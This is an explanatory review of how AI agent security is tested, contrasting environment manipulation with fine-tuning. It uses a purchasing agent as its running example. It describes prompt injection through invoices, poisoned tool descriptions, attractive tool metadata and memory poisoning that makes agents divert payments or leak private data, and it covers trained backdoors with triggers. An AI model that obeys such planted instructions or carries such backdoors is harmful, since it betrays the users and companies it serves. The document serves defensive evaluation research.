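# Environment manipulation versus training for evaluating the security of AI agents

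## The agent, its attackers and two ways to test it

An AI agent is software that prompts a language model repeatedly, turns its output into function calls, such as querying a database or sending an email, and feeds the results into the next prompt until the user's task is finished. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent in much this way in its guide to attacks on machine learning. An attacker who misleads an agent may get a payment, rather than just the bad text a chatbot would produce.

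Researchers test agents for this weakness in two ways. In environment manipulation, they leave the model unchanged and plant an attack in the material the agent reads. The environment is everything the agent reads or acts on apart from the model itself, including tools and their descriptions, tool outputs, files, memory and messages. In a training-based test, they first fine-tune the model on attack scenarios and then study the result. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to text.

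### A purchasing agent

An employee at a manufacturing company asks an AI purchasing agent to process an invoice. The agent opens the supplier's document, looks up the supplier in the company's records, checks notes it saved in earlier sessions, and prepares a payment. Each result goes into the agent's context, the text from which the model produces its next action. An attacker wants the payment to go to a different bank account.

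Such attacks already appear in the research literature. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) lists redirecting funds to unauthorised accounts as an example of an attacker's goal. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which requires a cryptographically signed mandate for each purchase. Instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products before the mandate was signed, so the signature was valid but authorised a purchase the user had not intended. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in industrial input documents and succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%), including 62.8% of those on procurement tasks. The models in that study were writing documents rather than making payments, so the figure does not carry over to the purchasing agent, but it does show that attacks planted in supplier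 paperwork can work.

The policy π_θ(a | c) describes the agent's behaviour as the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a, given context c. For the purchasing agent, c contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions, any notes retrieved from memory, and every action and result so far. After each action, the environment returns a new observation, which is added to c, and the model chooses its next action.

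Environment manipulation replaces c with an altered context c′ and keeps θ. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents this as injecting text δ at a location ℓ that the attacker can write to, then running the same agent on the same user request. A training-based test replaces θ with θ′. It may also change the context, since a researcher who has trained a fault into a model still needs an input that triggers it. The test is still training-based, because π_θ′ is no longer the policy the company deployed.

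Text in an invoice can affect the agent's actions because, as NIST points out, generative models combine the channel for data with the channel for instructions. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, slightly overstates this by saying that an email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's own request all reach the model as one undifferentiated stream. Developers do label the parts of a context by source, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trains its models to give system, developer and user instructions priority over text from tools. But the model learns that priority, and nothing in the architecture enforces it, so people run these tests to find out how well it holds up against hostile text.

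### Who can write to what

NIST sorts attackers on generative AI by what they control. Some have query access, meaning they can type to the model. Others control resources the model will read, part of the training data, or the model's parameters. In the purchasing example, the employee is honest, so direct queries are not a route of attack, and the other kinds of control are divided among six parties.

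| Party | Can write to | What changes | Test that reproduces this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Invoices, product descriptions, emails, record fields copied from them | Context | Environment manipulation |
| Tool publisher | A tool's name, description, parameters, code and outputs | Context, plus whatever the tool's code does by itself | Environment manipulation, with a separate review of the code |
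| Another agent | Messages to the purchasing agent; shared notes, if both agents use one store | Context | Environment manipulation |
| Provider of training data | Some of the examples on which the model trains | Weights, indirectly | Training-based test |
| Provider of model weights | The weights, before the company receives them | Weights, directly | Training-based test |
| Developer | Instructions, tools, permissions, memory, and the weights where the developer holds them | Either or both | Either |

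Most published environment tests concern the supplier in the top row. Shaw assumes an attacker who can place arbitrary text in third-party content but cannot see or change the user's prompt, the system prompt, the weights or the defences. Mou and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who can edit emails, documents, database records and tool outputs, but not the user's query, the system instructions, the tool implementations or the model. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the agent through something it reads, not from the user.

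A tool publisher has more ways to attack. *MalTool* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads a tool to a public platform, gives it a name and description that make it look useful, and puts malicious logic in its code. Shaw explicitly excludes attacks through tool descriptions, and Mou and colleagues exclude changes to tool implementations from their threat model. An agent could therefore do very well on both tests and still be vulnerable to a malicious tool.

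Memory has no row of its own because it is a place that several parties can reach. The attacker in *MemMorph* (2026) can only add a few records to an agent's long-term memory. It can write to the memory store directly, which assumes that someone has already broken into the store, or it can talk to the agent as an ordinary user and let the agent save the conversation as experience. Securing the database prevents direct writes, but an attacker can still add records through conversation.

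*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access for attackers who target training. An attacker may slip samples into the fine-tuning data, read and edit the weights, publish a poisoned adapter (a small file of weights that others download and merge into their own model), or use a commercial fine-tuning service, uploading data and observing the output. Research on training attacks and research on attacks against running systems largely cover different attackers. This survey deliberately excludes attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved content, while *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* covers attackers who act on the running system and excludes those who tamper with training.

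The developer's row needs a qualification for teams that build on hosted models. Shaw assumes these defenders cannot fine-tune because they do not control the weights. Unless the host offers a fine-tuning service, such a team can use only environment manipulation to test the agent it actually uses, and has to run any training-based test on another model.

### Reasons for fine-tuning on attacks

Researchers fine-tune models on attack scenarios for quite different purposes, and a reader who runs the purposes together will misread the results.

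A researcher might deliberately implant a fault by training the purchasing agent's model to pay a certain account whenever an invoice has a particular feature, and to behave normally otherwise. This fault is a backdoor, and the feature that activates it is the trigger. Since the researcher knows exactly what is wrong with the model, it can serve as a model organism, a test case for methods meant to find such faults. A high rate of diverted payments is expected, because the researcher trained the model to divert them. The experiment can show whether the fault survives further training and whether the company's checks would catch it.

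Other attackers aim to remove safeguards. NIST uses the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for attacks that remove a model's refusals by changing its parameters. Li and colleagues place these under a wider heading, "safety alignment drift", which covers any broad departure from the model's original safety behaviour and requires no trigger. Drift can also be unintentional. In their experiments, fine-tuning on entirely benign samples could compromise the safety training of models that had learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken safeguards either when a thief or customer with access to the weights does it deliberately, or when a well-meaning developer adapts the model to procurement work.

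Fine-tuning can also make a model more resistant to attack, which is called hardening. Mou and colleagues rewarded a model for completing the user's task and penalised it for completing the attacker's. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the attacker's success rate on their benchmark fell from 36.1% to 18.1%. If the company deploys a hardened model, θ′ becomes the new θ, and every environment test run on the old model is out of date.

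All of this differs from training the *attacker's* model. In *PISmith* (2026), an attack model with its own parameters φ writes injected text, which a target model reads. The attack model gets a reward of 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it does not, and reinforcement learning updates φ. The target's weights θ stay fixed, and the attacker can only query the target. *Learning to Inject* (2026) and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) have the same structure. All three papers train an attack model, but for the agent under test, this is environment manipulation by an attacker that adapts to its target.

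*GPT-Red* combines the two. OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied population of defender models together, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. It then used the attacker in training GPT-5.6. A headline about GPT-Red could therefore refer to an environment test, in which the finished attacker targets a finished model, or to hardening, in which the training makes GPT-5.6 harder to attack.

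### What a success rate measures

The usual score in this field is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches a defined goal. Shaw gives it a precise form. For each attack scenario s, let C(s) be the tool calls that the agent executed, and let G_s be a condition on those calls that is true exactly when the attacker has won. Then

ASR = (number of attack scenarios in which G_s(C(s)) is true) / (number of attack scenarios).

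For the purchasing agent, G_s might require a payment call with the attacker's account number. Requiring any payment call would not be enough, since a normal run also ends in one.

ASR should be measured alongside utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present, because an agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that places agents in simulated email, banking, travel and office settings, scores both whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it executed the injected goal. The same attack can worsen both results. Mou and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of benign tasks in clean environments and 41.3% under attacks they label multi-turn, which succeeded 58% of the time. An attack can do harm by disrupting the user's task, even when the attacker's goal isn't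 achieved.

Neither utility nor ASR has a standard definition. Shaw's utility measure counts a task as complete if the agent called every tool the task requires, so a payment prepared for the wrong amount would still count. Mou and colleagues break each task, benign or malicious, into conditions on the final state of the environment and score the fraction satisfied, so a partly successful attack counts partially towards their ASR. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 benchmarks in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* and concluded that "ASR" may refer to producing prohibited text, selecting a malicious tool, disclosing information or altering an external system. They propose to separate model compromise, agent compromise and system impact. For example, if a supplier's document contains a false account number, the model may repeat it in a summary (model compromise), the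 agent may put it into a payment order (agent compromise), and the bank may transfer the money (system impact).

The results also depend on how runs are judged. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent system. Its two judging procedures gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates of partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. *Climbing the Hill* uses the success rate of a single attempt as its objective. One of the experiments in *GPT-Red* counts a scenario as a success if at least one of many attempts works. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed about 56% of the time.

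### From success rate to risk

Even a carefully defined ASR is usually a conditional probability. It gives the chance that the attack works *once the payload has reached the agent*, the payload being the text or data that the attacker plants. A company wants to know something else, namely the chance that an attacker gets the money. Two more things have to happen for that. The attacker must gain access to a surface that the agent might read, and the payload must actually enter the agent's context. By the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities,

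P(successful attack) = P(access) × P(delivery, given access) × P(success, given delivery).

In a made-up example, a fraudster has a 0.1 chance of getting a document into the company's supplier files. If the document gets in, there is a 0.5 chance that the agent opens it and reaches the relevant passage. The ASR is 0.04, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.002. If the attacker is instead an existing supplier, whose invoices routinely go into the files, the chance of access rises to 1 and the chance of success rises to 0.02. The risk is ten times as great, although the model and its benchmark scores are unchanged.

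*Hidden in Memory* (2026) provides a precedent for this calculation. It studies false records planted in an agent's memory, and computes an end-to-end rate by multiplying the rates at which a record is written, later retrieved and then used, each conditional on the previous steps. For one retrieval setting, it substitutes the usage rate measured in another, and rightly marks the product as approximate. The product is exact only when each rate was measured under the conditions that the previous steps produce.

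Delivery needs its own term because it can fail without the model having resisted anything. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed payloads at five depths in 20 scenarios, so that the agent would meet them after one tool call, after two, and so on. Between the first depth and the third, each extra turn cut the attack's odds of success roughly threefold. The study attributes this drop to failed delivery rather than growing resistance. With each step deeper, the agent finished its task before meeting the payload in another three or four scenarios.

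Many tests deal with this by arranging delivery in advance. *GPT-Red* typically inserts the attack at a preset point in the defender's run. *ToolHazard* first runs the agent without an attack, keeps only the injection points that the agent reads, and prioritises those it reads earliest. This is a sensible way to study how a model handles hostile text, but the resulting ASR applies only when the attack reaches the agent, and does so at a favourable moment, since Mou and colleagues found that earlier injections succeed more often. They say that their framework does not directly estimate production risk. Other tests count trials in which the attack never reaches the agent, as happened with 39 of 43 payloads in a benchmark that Shaw audited.

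A result from one kind of test supports conclusions about some attackers but not others. In Shaw's corrected test of a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded with no defences in place, an ASR of 2.3%. If the purchasing agent ran on this model, the result would give some reassurance about a supplier who hides fixed instructions in a document, though with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 12%. It would give much less reassurance about a supplier who can revise the text after each failure, and none about a tool publisher or whoever trained the model. Now suppose that a researcher fine-tunes a similar model to divert payments on a trigger, and that the company's checks miss it. This is evidence about what a dishonest provider of weights could get past the company, but not that the deployed model contains such a fault or that a supplier could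 introduce one through an invoice.

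## Attacks placed in tool outputs and tool descriptions

### One test from start to finish

Suppose the company wants to know what a dishonest supplier could do to its purchasing agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated bank that comes close to this case. In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker tries to get as much money as possible sent to the attacker's own account.

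A user task consists of an instruction in ordinary language and a short program that checks whether the agent has carried it out. The program compares the simulated bank before and after the run, and can also inspect the agent's final answer. An injection task has the same two parts, but its instruction describes the attacker's goal and its program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task in an environment with every injection task there. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 tests. The office, Slack and travel environments bring the total to 629.

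The simulated records contain placeholders in fields that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the tester fills them with the attacker's text. Each user task comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so the tester knows which records a competent agent will open and can put the attacker's text there. For their main comparison of models, Debenedetti and colleagues used a generic message claiming that the agent had to do the attacker's task before the user's.

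The agent then has to plan its own way through the task, which can take up to 18 tool calls. When it stops, the two checking programs give one of four results.

| | Attacker receives nothing | Attacker receives money |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill paid correctly** | The agent did its job and resisted | The attack succeeded, and the user may not notice |
| **Bill not paid correctly** | The payload disrupted the task, or the agent made a mistake of its own | The attack succeeded and the user's task failed |

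The attack success rate (ASR) counts runs in the right-hand column. "Utility under attack" counts only runs in the top left cell, because Debenedetti and colleagues require a correct result with no side effects from the attack. They also run every user task without a payload. Without that baseline, a tester could not tell whether a run in the bottom left cell failed because the attack disrupted the agent or because the agent would have failed anyway.

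Debenedetti and colleagues check results with fixed programs because a payload that redirects the agent might also redirect a language model acting as judge. But the final state of the records doesn't always show whether an attack succeeded. If an attacker only wants the agent to look up a confidential price, the database doesn't change, so the tester has to search the list of tool calls for the lookup.

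An attack can also fail because the agent was unable to do what the attacker asked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo controls for this by giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't make a transfer even for its own user, its failure to make one for an attacker is not evidence that it resisted the attack. This matters when comparing models. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it.

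A few months earlier, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) had published a simpler test, *InjecAgent*. They combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, they assumed that the agent had already made the right first tool call, gave it a response containing the attacker's instruction, and looked at what it did next. The agent therefore never had to find the poisoned record itself. If the attacker wanted data stolen and then emailed, GPT-4 made up the stolen data so that the test could continue. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked a detail the harmful tool needed, so those attacks could not work until Zhan and colleagues repaired them by hand.

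The scores in both papers are now out of date. InjecAgent's basic attacks succeeded against GPT-4 24% of the time. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents of mid-2024, which solved fewer than two thirds of the tasks even without an attack. AgentDojo's design is still in use. *agentdojo inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalogue, adds tests for mass data theft and for attacks that run code on a remote machine. The UK government's evaluation library, Inspect Evals, also includes *AgentDojo*, with an extension that the US AI Safety Institute wrote for a joint exercise with its British counterpart.

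### Text that arrives with the tool

An invoice can affect an agent only after the agent opens it, but a tool's description is in the model's context from the start. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The software running the agent connects to a server, receives each tool's name and description, and adds them to the model's context before the user asks for anything. The model uses these descriptions to choose which tool to call. A payload in a description is therefore in the context during every task, even if the agent never calls that tool.

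The attacker is also different: the tool's publisher rather than a supplier. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the malicious provider of an MCP server from the "content adversary" who plants text in outside material. The company's defences differ too. It can read a tool's description before installing the tool, but it can hardly read every invoice. That review covers only the text the server sent that day, which may change later.

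Tool poisoning means planting misleading or malicious text in a tool's name, description or parameters. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it, *MCPTox*, from 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a real server's list, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded the tool call it produced. They report 1,312 tests, but their counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

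In these tests, the agent never has to run the poisoned tool. The tool's description states a false rule, which the agent follows when it uses one of the server's legitimate tools. For the purchasing agent, the description of an unrelated tool might claim that payments must go through a certain account. When the employee asks for an ordinary payment, the agent uses the company's own payment tool with the wrong account number. Attacks like this, which alter a parameter of a call the user wanted, succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks meant to make the agent call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the function that the poisoned tool pretended to offer, and 26.7% when the user asked for something related. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed parameter is harder to spot because the call still matches the request.

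Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, with a high of 72.8% for o1-mini. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

MCPTox uses real servers, but its runs are much shorter than real work. Wang and colleagues scored the call that the model produced, without checking what the server would have done with it or whether the user's task was finished. Longer tasks may be less favourable to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues wrote a simple poisoned description with an instruction to use the attacker's tool whenever a certain kind of text appeared, then made that text appear at different points in a 20-round task. Some larger models followed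 the instruction in the early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon fell close to zero, even though the description was in the context throughout. Zhou and colleagues also built a stronger attack that lasts longer, so the decline applies to simple payloads rather than to tool poisoning in general.

### A tool that gives no instructions

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attractive Metadata Attack* that an attacker can get an agent to choose a malicious tool without using the suspicious commands that a company reviewing tool descriptions would probably look for. They had a language model write names, descriptions and parameter lists for the tool, measured how often a simulated agent chose it over legitimate tools, and based each new batch on the most successful versions. The finished description is valid and only makes the tool sound like the best one for the job.

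The agents in this study worked in ten simulated settings, such as portfolio management and IT operations. Each agent had a user profile with 11 kinds of personal information and a system prompt that prohibited disclosing any of it. Once an agent chose the malicious tool, it usually filled in the tool's parameters, including private details. The scores for leaked data were nearly as high as the rates at which agents called the tool.

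Those rates ranged from 81% to 95% across four models when the attacker knew the agent's field of work and the tools it already had. Without that knowledge, they ranged from 23% for GPT-4o-mini to 83% for Gemma-3 27B. A publisher who markets a tool to procurement departments would know a good deal about the purchasing agent's work, so the higher range may be the better estimate for this example.

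Mo and colleagues report that defences in the prompt do little against the attack, but their results support this only for the well-informed attacker. A rule telling the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered that attacker's success rate by at most 6.6 points. Against the uninformed attacker, the same rule lowered the success rate from 83.1% to 60.8% for Gemma-3 and from 23.1% to 11.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

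The study also shows that an attack's measured success rate depends on what the tester counts as success. Mo and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the agent calls the attacker's tool, but Wang and colleagues count that as a failure because they were studying attacks that work through legitimate tools and leave less of a trace. In 18.9% of the attacks that Wang and colleagues counted as failures, the agent tried to call the poisoned tool. If that tool contained malicious code, the company would be unlikely to consider the attack a failure.

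### The same payload in two places

Wang and colleagues took a first step towards testing whether a model that resists injected tool outputs is also likely to resist poisoned tool descriptions. They moved InjecAgent's payloads into tool descriptions and tested them on Qwen3-8B. These payloads succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and 0.0% with it off, while payloads they had written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time. They concluded that existing tests of tool outputs cannot replace tests of tool poisoning. However, the two sets of payloads differed in wording and in the actions they were meant to trigger, and the experiment covered only one small model.

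In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared attacks in tool outputs and tool descriptions in a controlled experiment. They tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four task suites. For each pair of user task and injection task, they wrote one payload and placed the same bytes either in a tool's output or in that tool's description. They kept the available tools, the tasks and the test for success the same, and made 6,830 attempts in total.

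The averages over the four suites look like this for six of the models:

| Model | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini-3-Flash ranked as more secure than GPT-4.1 when attacks were placed in tool outputs, but less secure when they were placed in tool descriptions. The order reversed for 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%). The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office suite.

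Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs. For these 13 models and this payload, then, a buyer can infer almost nothing about how the models rank on descriptions from how they rank on tool outputs.

Two models account for much of the disagreement, however. Based on the published averages, Gemini-3-Flash changes places with 11 of the other 12 models and GPT-4.1 with nine. Without these two, 16 of the 55 pairs among the remaining 11 models change order. That is 29%, which is still too many for a buyer to ignore but well below the 50% expected by chance.

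The amount of risk that a test of tool outputs misses also varies widely between models. For each suite, Sakib and colleagues subtracted the success rate for tool outputs from the higher of the two success rates. The average gap was 9.1 points, but the median model's was only 1.4. The gap was 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4, and without those two models the average falls to 2.1. For most of the models, testing outputs alone would have been enough to estimate the risk roughly correctly.

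The exceptions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, were the models that looked safest against attacks in tool outputs. They were the only models with an attack success rate below 10% through tool outputs, but both had rates far above 10% through tool descriptions. Developers may have trained newer models to distrust tool outputs without giving descriptions the same attention. The experiment did not test this explanation, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

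Several features of the design limit how far these results generalize. Both conditions assume that the attacker controls a tool, so the output condition doesn't quite match the case of the dishonest supplier. Sakib and colleagues also appended the payload to the end of the tool's output, whereas AgentDojo's own placeholders are inside realistic content. And an agent sees a tool's output only after calling the tool, but it always has the description. Since the success rates count every attempt, part of the gap between outputs and descriptions could come from whether the payload reached the model rather than from how the model treats the text.

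The wording of the payload also matters. Sakib and colleagues used one template throughout, which presented the attacker's goal as a requirement for using the tool. This may seem more natural in a tool's description than in its output. In a follow-up on models that were vulnerable to poisoned descriptions, the goal alone succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the full template succeeded 42.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues had attributed the failure of InjecAgent's payloads to the lack of a stated condition for acting, but when Sakib and colleagues removed that condition from their template, the success rate rose to 51.7%. So the explanation probably doesn't hold for all models.

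A small replication outside AgentDojo tested four models on four simple scenarios, including a redirected payment, for a total of 160 runs. Gemini-3-Flash was again much more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions, and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable to attacks in tool outputs. But the result for Llama-3.3-70B reversed. In AgentDojo, attacks on it had average success rates of 32.3% through outputs and 4.8% through descriptions, compared with 25% and 75% in the replication. The replication supports the claim that models differ in which surface is weaker, but it also suggests that a given model's weaker surface can depend on the setup.

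### Predicting the weaker surface

If a model's weaker surface stayed the same across different kinds of work, a tester could save effort by looking it up in earlier results. Sakib and colleagues tried this by holding out one suite at a time. They used the other three to pick each model's weaker surface, then attacked only that surface in the held-out suite. The choice was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%).

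Attacks on the predicted surface succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always attacking through outputs and 46.5% for always choosing the surface that turned out to be more vulnerable. Using the prediction therefore achieved most of the possible gain. However, with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point gain runs from −1.5 to 18.2, so there may be no gain on other models.

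Results from other companies' models did not help in choosing which surface to test. When Sakib and colleagues used no data from the model's own provider, the success rate was 30.5%, lower than if they had tested outputs every time. Trying five pairs of tasks on both surfaces in the new setting gave a success rate of 44.1%, about the same as using results from three other suites. This takes ten runs, which a company could easily do for its own purchasing agent.

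### Defences on both surfaces

A defence can also look better or worse depending on where the tester puts the payload. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking suite. The first repeats the user's request in the prompt. The second, spotlighting, puts markers around tool output so that the model can recognise it as data. The third, a filter, inspects the tool descriptions and withholds some from the model.

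| Defence | ASR through tool output | ASR through tool description | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request reduced successful attacks through tool outputs by more than 40%, but did not reduce those through tool descriptions. A company that tested only outputs would have good reason to adopt this defense, but would remain just as exposed to a publisher who puts attacks in tool descriptions. The slight increases in successful attacks through descriptions mean little because the test covered so few models and only one suite.

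Sakib and colleagues also describe spotlighting as substantially reducing attacks through tool outputs, but their figures show a drop of only 0.7 points. The only evidence that a defence can work on one surface and fail on the other therefore comes from repeating the request. The tool filter stopped every attack on both surfaces, but it did so by hiding tools, and the agents then completed barely a quarter of their legitimate tasks.

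### The limits of a clean result

An environment test measures how a model with fixed weights responds to a specific payload in a specific place, such as a tool output or tool description. The tester can run the same task with and without the payload and attribute a consistent difference in the agent's behaviour to the planted text.

None of the 403 attempts against GPT-5.4 through tool outputs succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the payload's true success rate on that surface is below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. Another thousand failures would lower that limit but would not reveal that the same payload worked 29.4% of the time in a tool description. Testing both surfaces would still miss a weakness to false notes in the agent's memory or to messages from another agent.

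Testing more surfaces would not solve the problem of a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know which input triggers it. Suppose the model diverts payments only when an invoice carries one six-digit reference number, and otherwise resists injections as well as a model without a backdoor. If the company ran 629 tests, as many as in the original AgentDojo, and gave each invoice a different random reference number, the chance of hitting the trigger would be 629 in a million, or about 0.06%.

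## Attacks placed in memory and in messages from other agents

The purchasing agent keeps notes between sessions, which might include a supplier's preferred payment date. If a dishonest supplier gets a false account number into those notes, the agent may still be using it months later, after the original invoice has left its context. Researchers call this memory poisoning. AgentDojo can't detect it because each run ends with the user's current task.

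### From invoice to payment in four steps

Before a poisoned note can divert a payment, the agent has to read the supplier's text, store something from it, retrieve that record during a later task, and act on it. The success rate for one later task is therefore a product:

P(payment diverted) = P(reads) × P(stores | reads) × P(retrieves | stores) × P(acts | retrieves),

where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps took place. *Hidden in Memory* uses the same calculation without the first factor.

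In a made-up example, the agent reads the relevant passage with probability 0.8 and, if so, stores the false account number with probability 0.6. It retrieves the stored record in half of its later payment tasks and uses the number in a quarter of those. The probability that it uses the false number in a given later payment task is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.06.

A tester who starts partway through the attack measures a higher attack success rate (ASR) for the same agent. Writing the false record directly into the memory store skips the first two steps and gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Pasting the record into the agent's context, as if the agent had just retrieved it, gives 0.25. A paper could report any of these three numbers as its ASR.

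The 0.06 also covers only one later task, and a stored record can do harm repeatedly. If the agent makes twenty more payments, each independent of the others, a stored record diverts at least one with probability 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. Multiplying by the 0.48 chance that the agent stored the record gives about 45%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the payments share one record and one model and the attack therefore tends to succeed or fail on all of them together, but it would still be far above 6%.

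### Who writes the record

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on agents through long-term memory or a knowledge base, according to *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026). The attacker plants malicious records and optimises a trigger that makes the agent retrieve them. The backdoor is in the stored records rather than the model's weights, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model, and the company could remove the backdoor by deleting the records.

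AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store. That is a strong assumption when the attacker is a supplier, and someone who has broken into the company's database may have easier ways to steal money. The attacker could instead make the agent write the record itself.

In *MemMorph*, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time when the researchers put the records directly into the agent's memory, and 71.4% when the agent saved the same records from a conversation. But a weaker version of the attack dropped from 52.8% to 16.8%, so putting the records in directly made it look about three times as effective as it was.

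Nearly all of that drop occurred at retrieval, before the agent acted. The agent retrieved at least one of the weaker records in 73.7% of tasks with direct seeding, compared with 25.1% when it had saved them itself. If every success involved a retrieved record, the agent acted on 72% of retrievals with direct seeding and 67% without it. When saving the records, the agent had rewritten them so heavily that later searches missed them.

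In MemMorph, the attacker has to chat with the agent as one of its users, which a supplier usually can't do. Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only publish content and wait. They hid an instruction in the text of a quiz question, which a user then gave to the agent to answer. The instruction was to remember to share information with an outside account whenever the agent did a certain kind of office task, such as creating a calendar event. They made 360 of these items as plain text, images and PDFs, and tested them on OpenClaw and Claude Code, two agent programs that run on the user's own computer. Both programs ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't apply to Anthropic's models.

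OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions, the rule caused a leak in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than its storage rate, so it can't be a share of all attempts. The later trials seem to have started with the rule already in memory. If so, the chance that one published item leads to a leak in a given later task is about 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code.

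A single-session test can make an agent look safer than it is. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Max, the planted text caused an immediate leak only 6.4% of the time. But the agent stored the rule in 61.7% of trials, and the stored rule caused a leak in 70.0% of later trials.

Huang and colleagues also tried a defence in which they reminded the agent, before and after the user's request, not to save rules from outside sources or act on them without the user's confirmation. In the calendar tests on Claude Code, the reminder cut storage from images from 65.6% to 2.2%, but storage from plain text fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder did not reduce the leak rate, which stayed at 96.7%.

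### The same payload in five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the later steps separately. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences, with each task run as a new session with an empty context. The attacker's only action was to add a payload to one tool result in the first session. At the end of each session, the memory system processed it as usual. At the start of the next, the system retrieved the records it selected as relevant to the new request. A language model judged whether the stored and retrieved records still carried the payload's meaning.

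For the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, the results with GPT-5.6 Luna were as follows.

| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the payload | Later tasks in which it retrieved the payload | Share of those retrievals the agent acted on | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
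| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

For Mem0, the share of later tasks affected is 0.567 × 0.139 = 0.079. Multiplying by the storage rate as well would be wrong, because the retrieval rate already includes tasks in runs where Mem0 had stored nothing.

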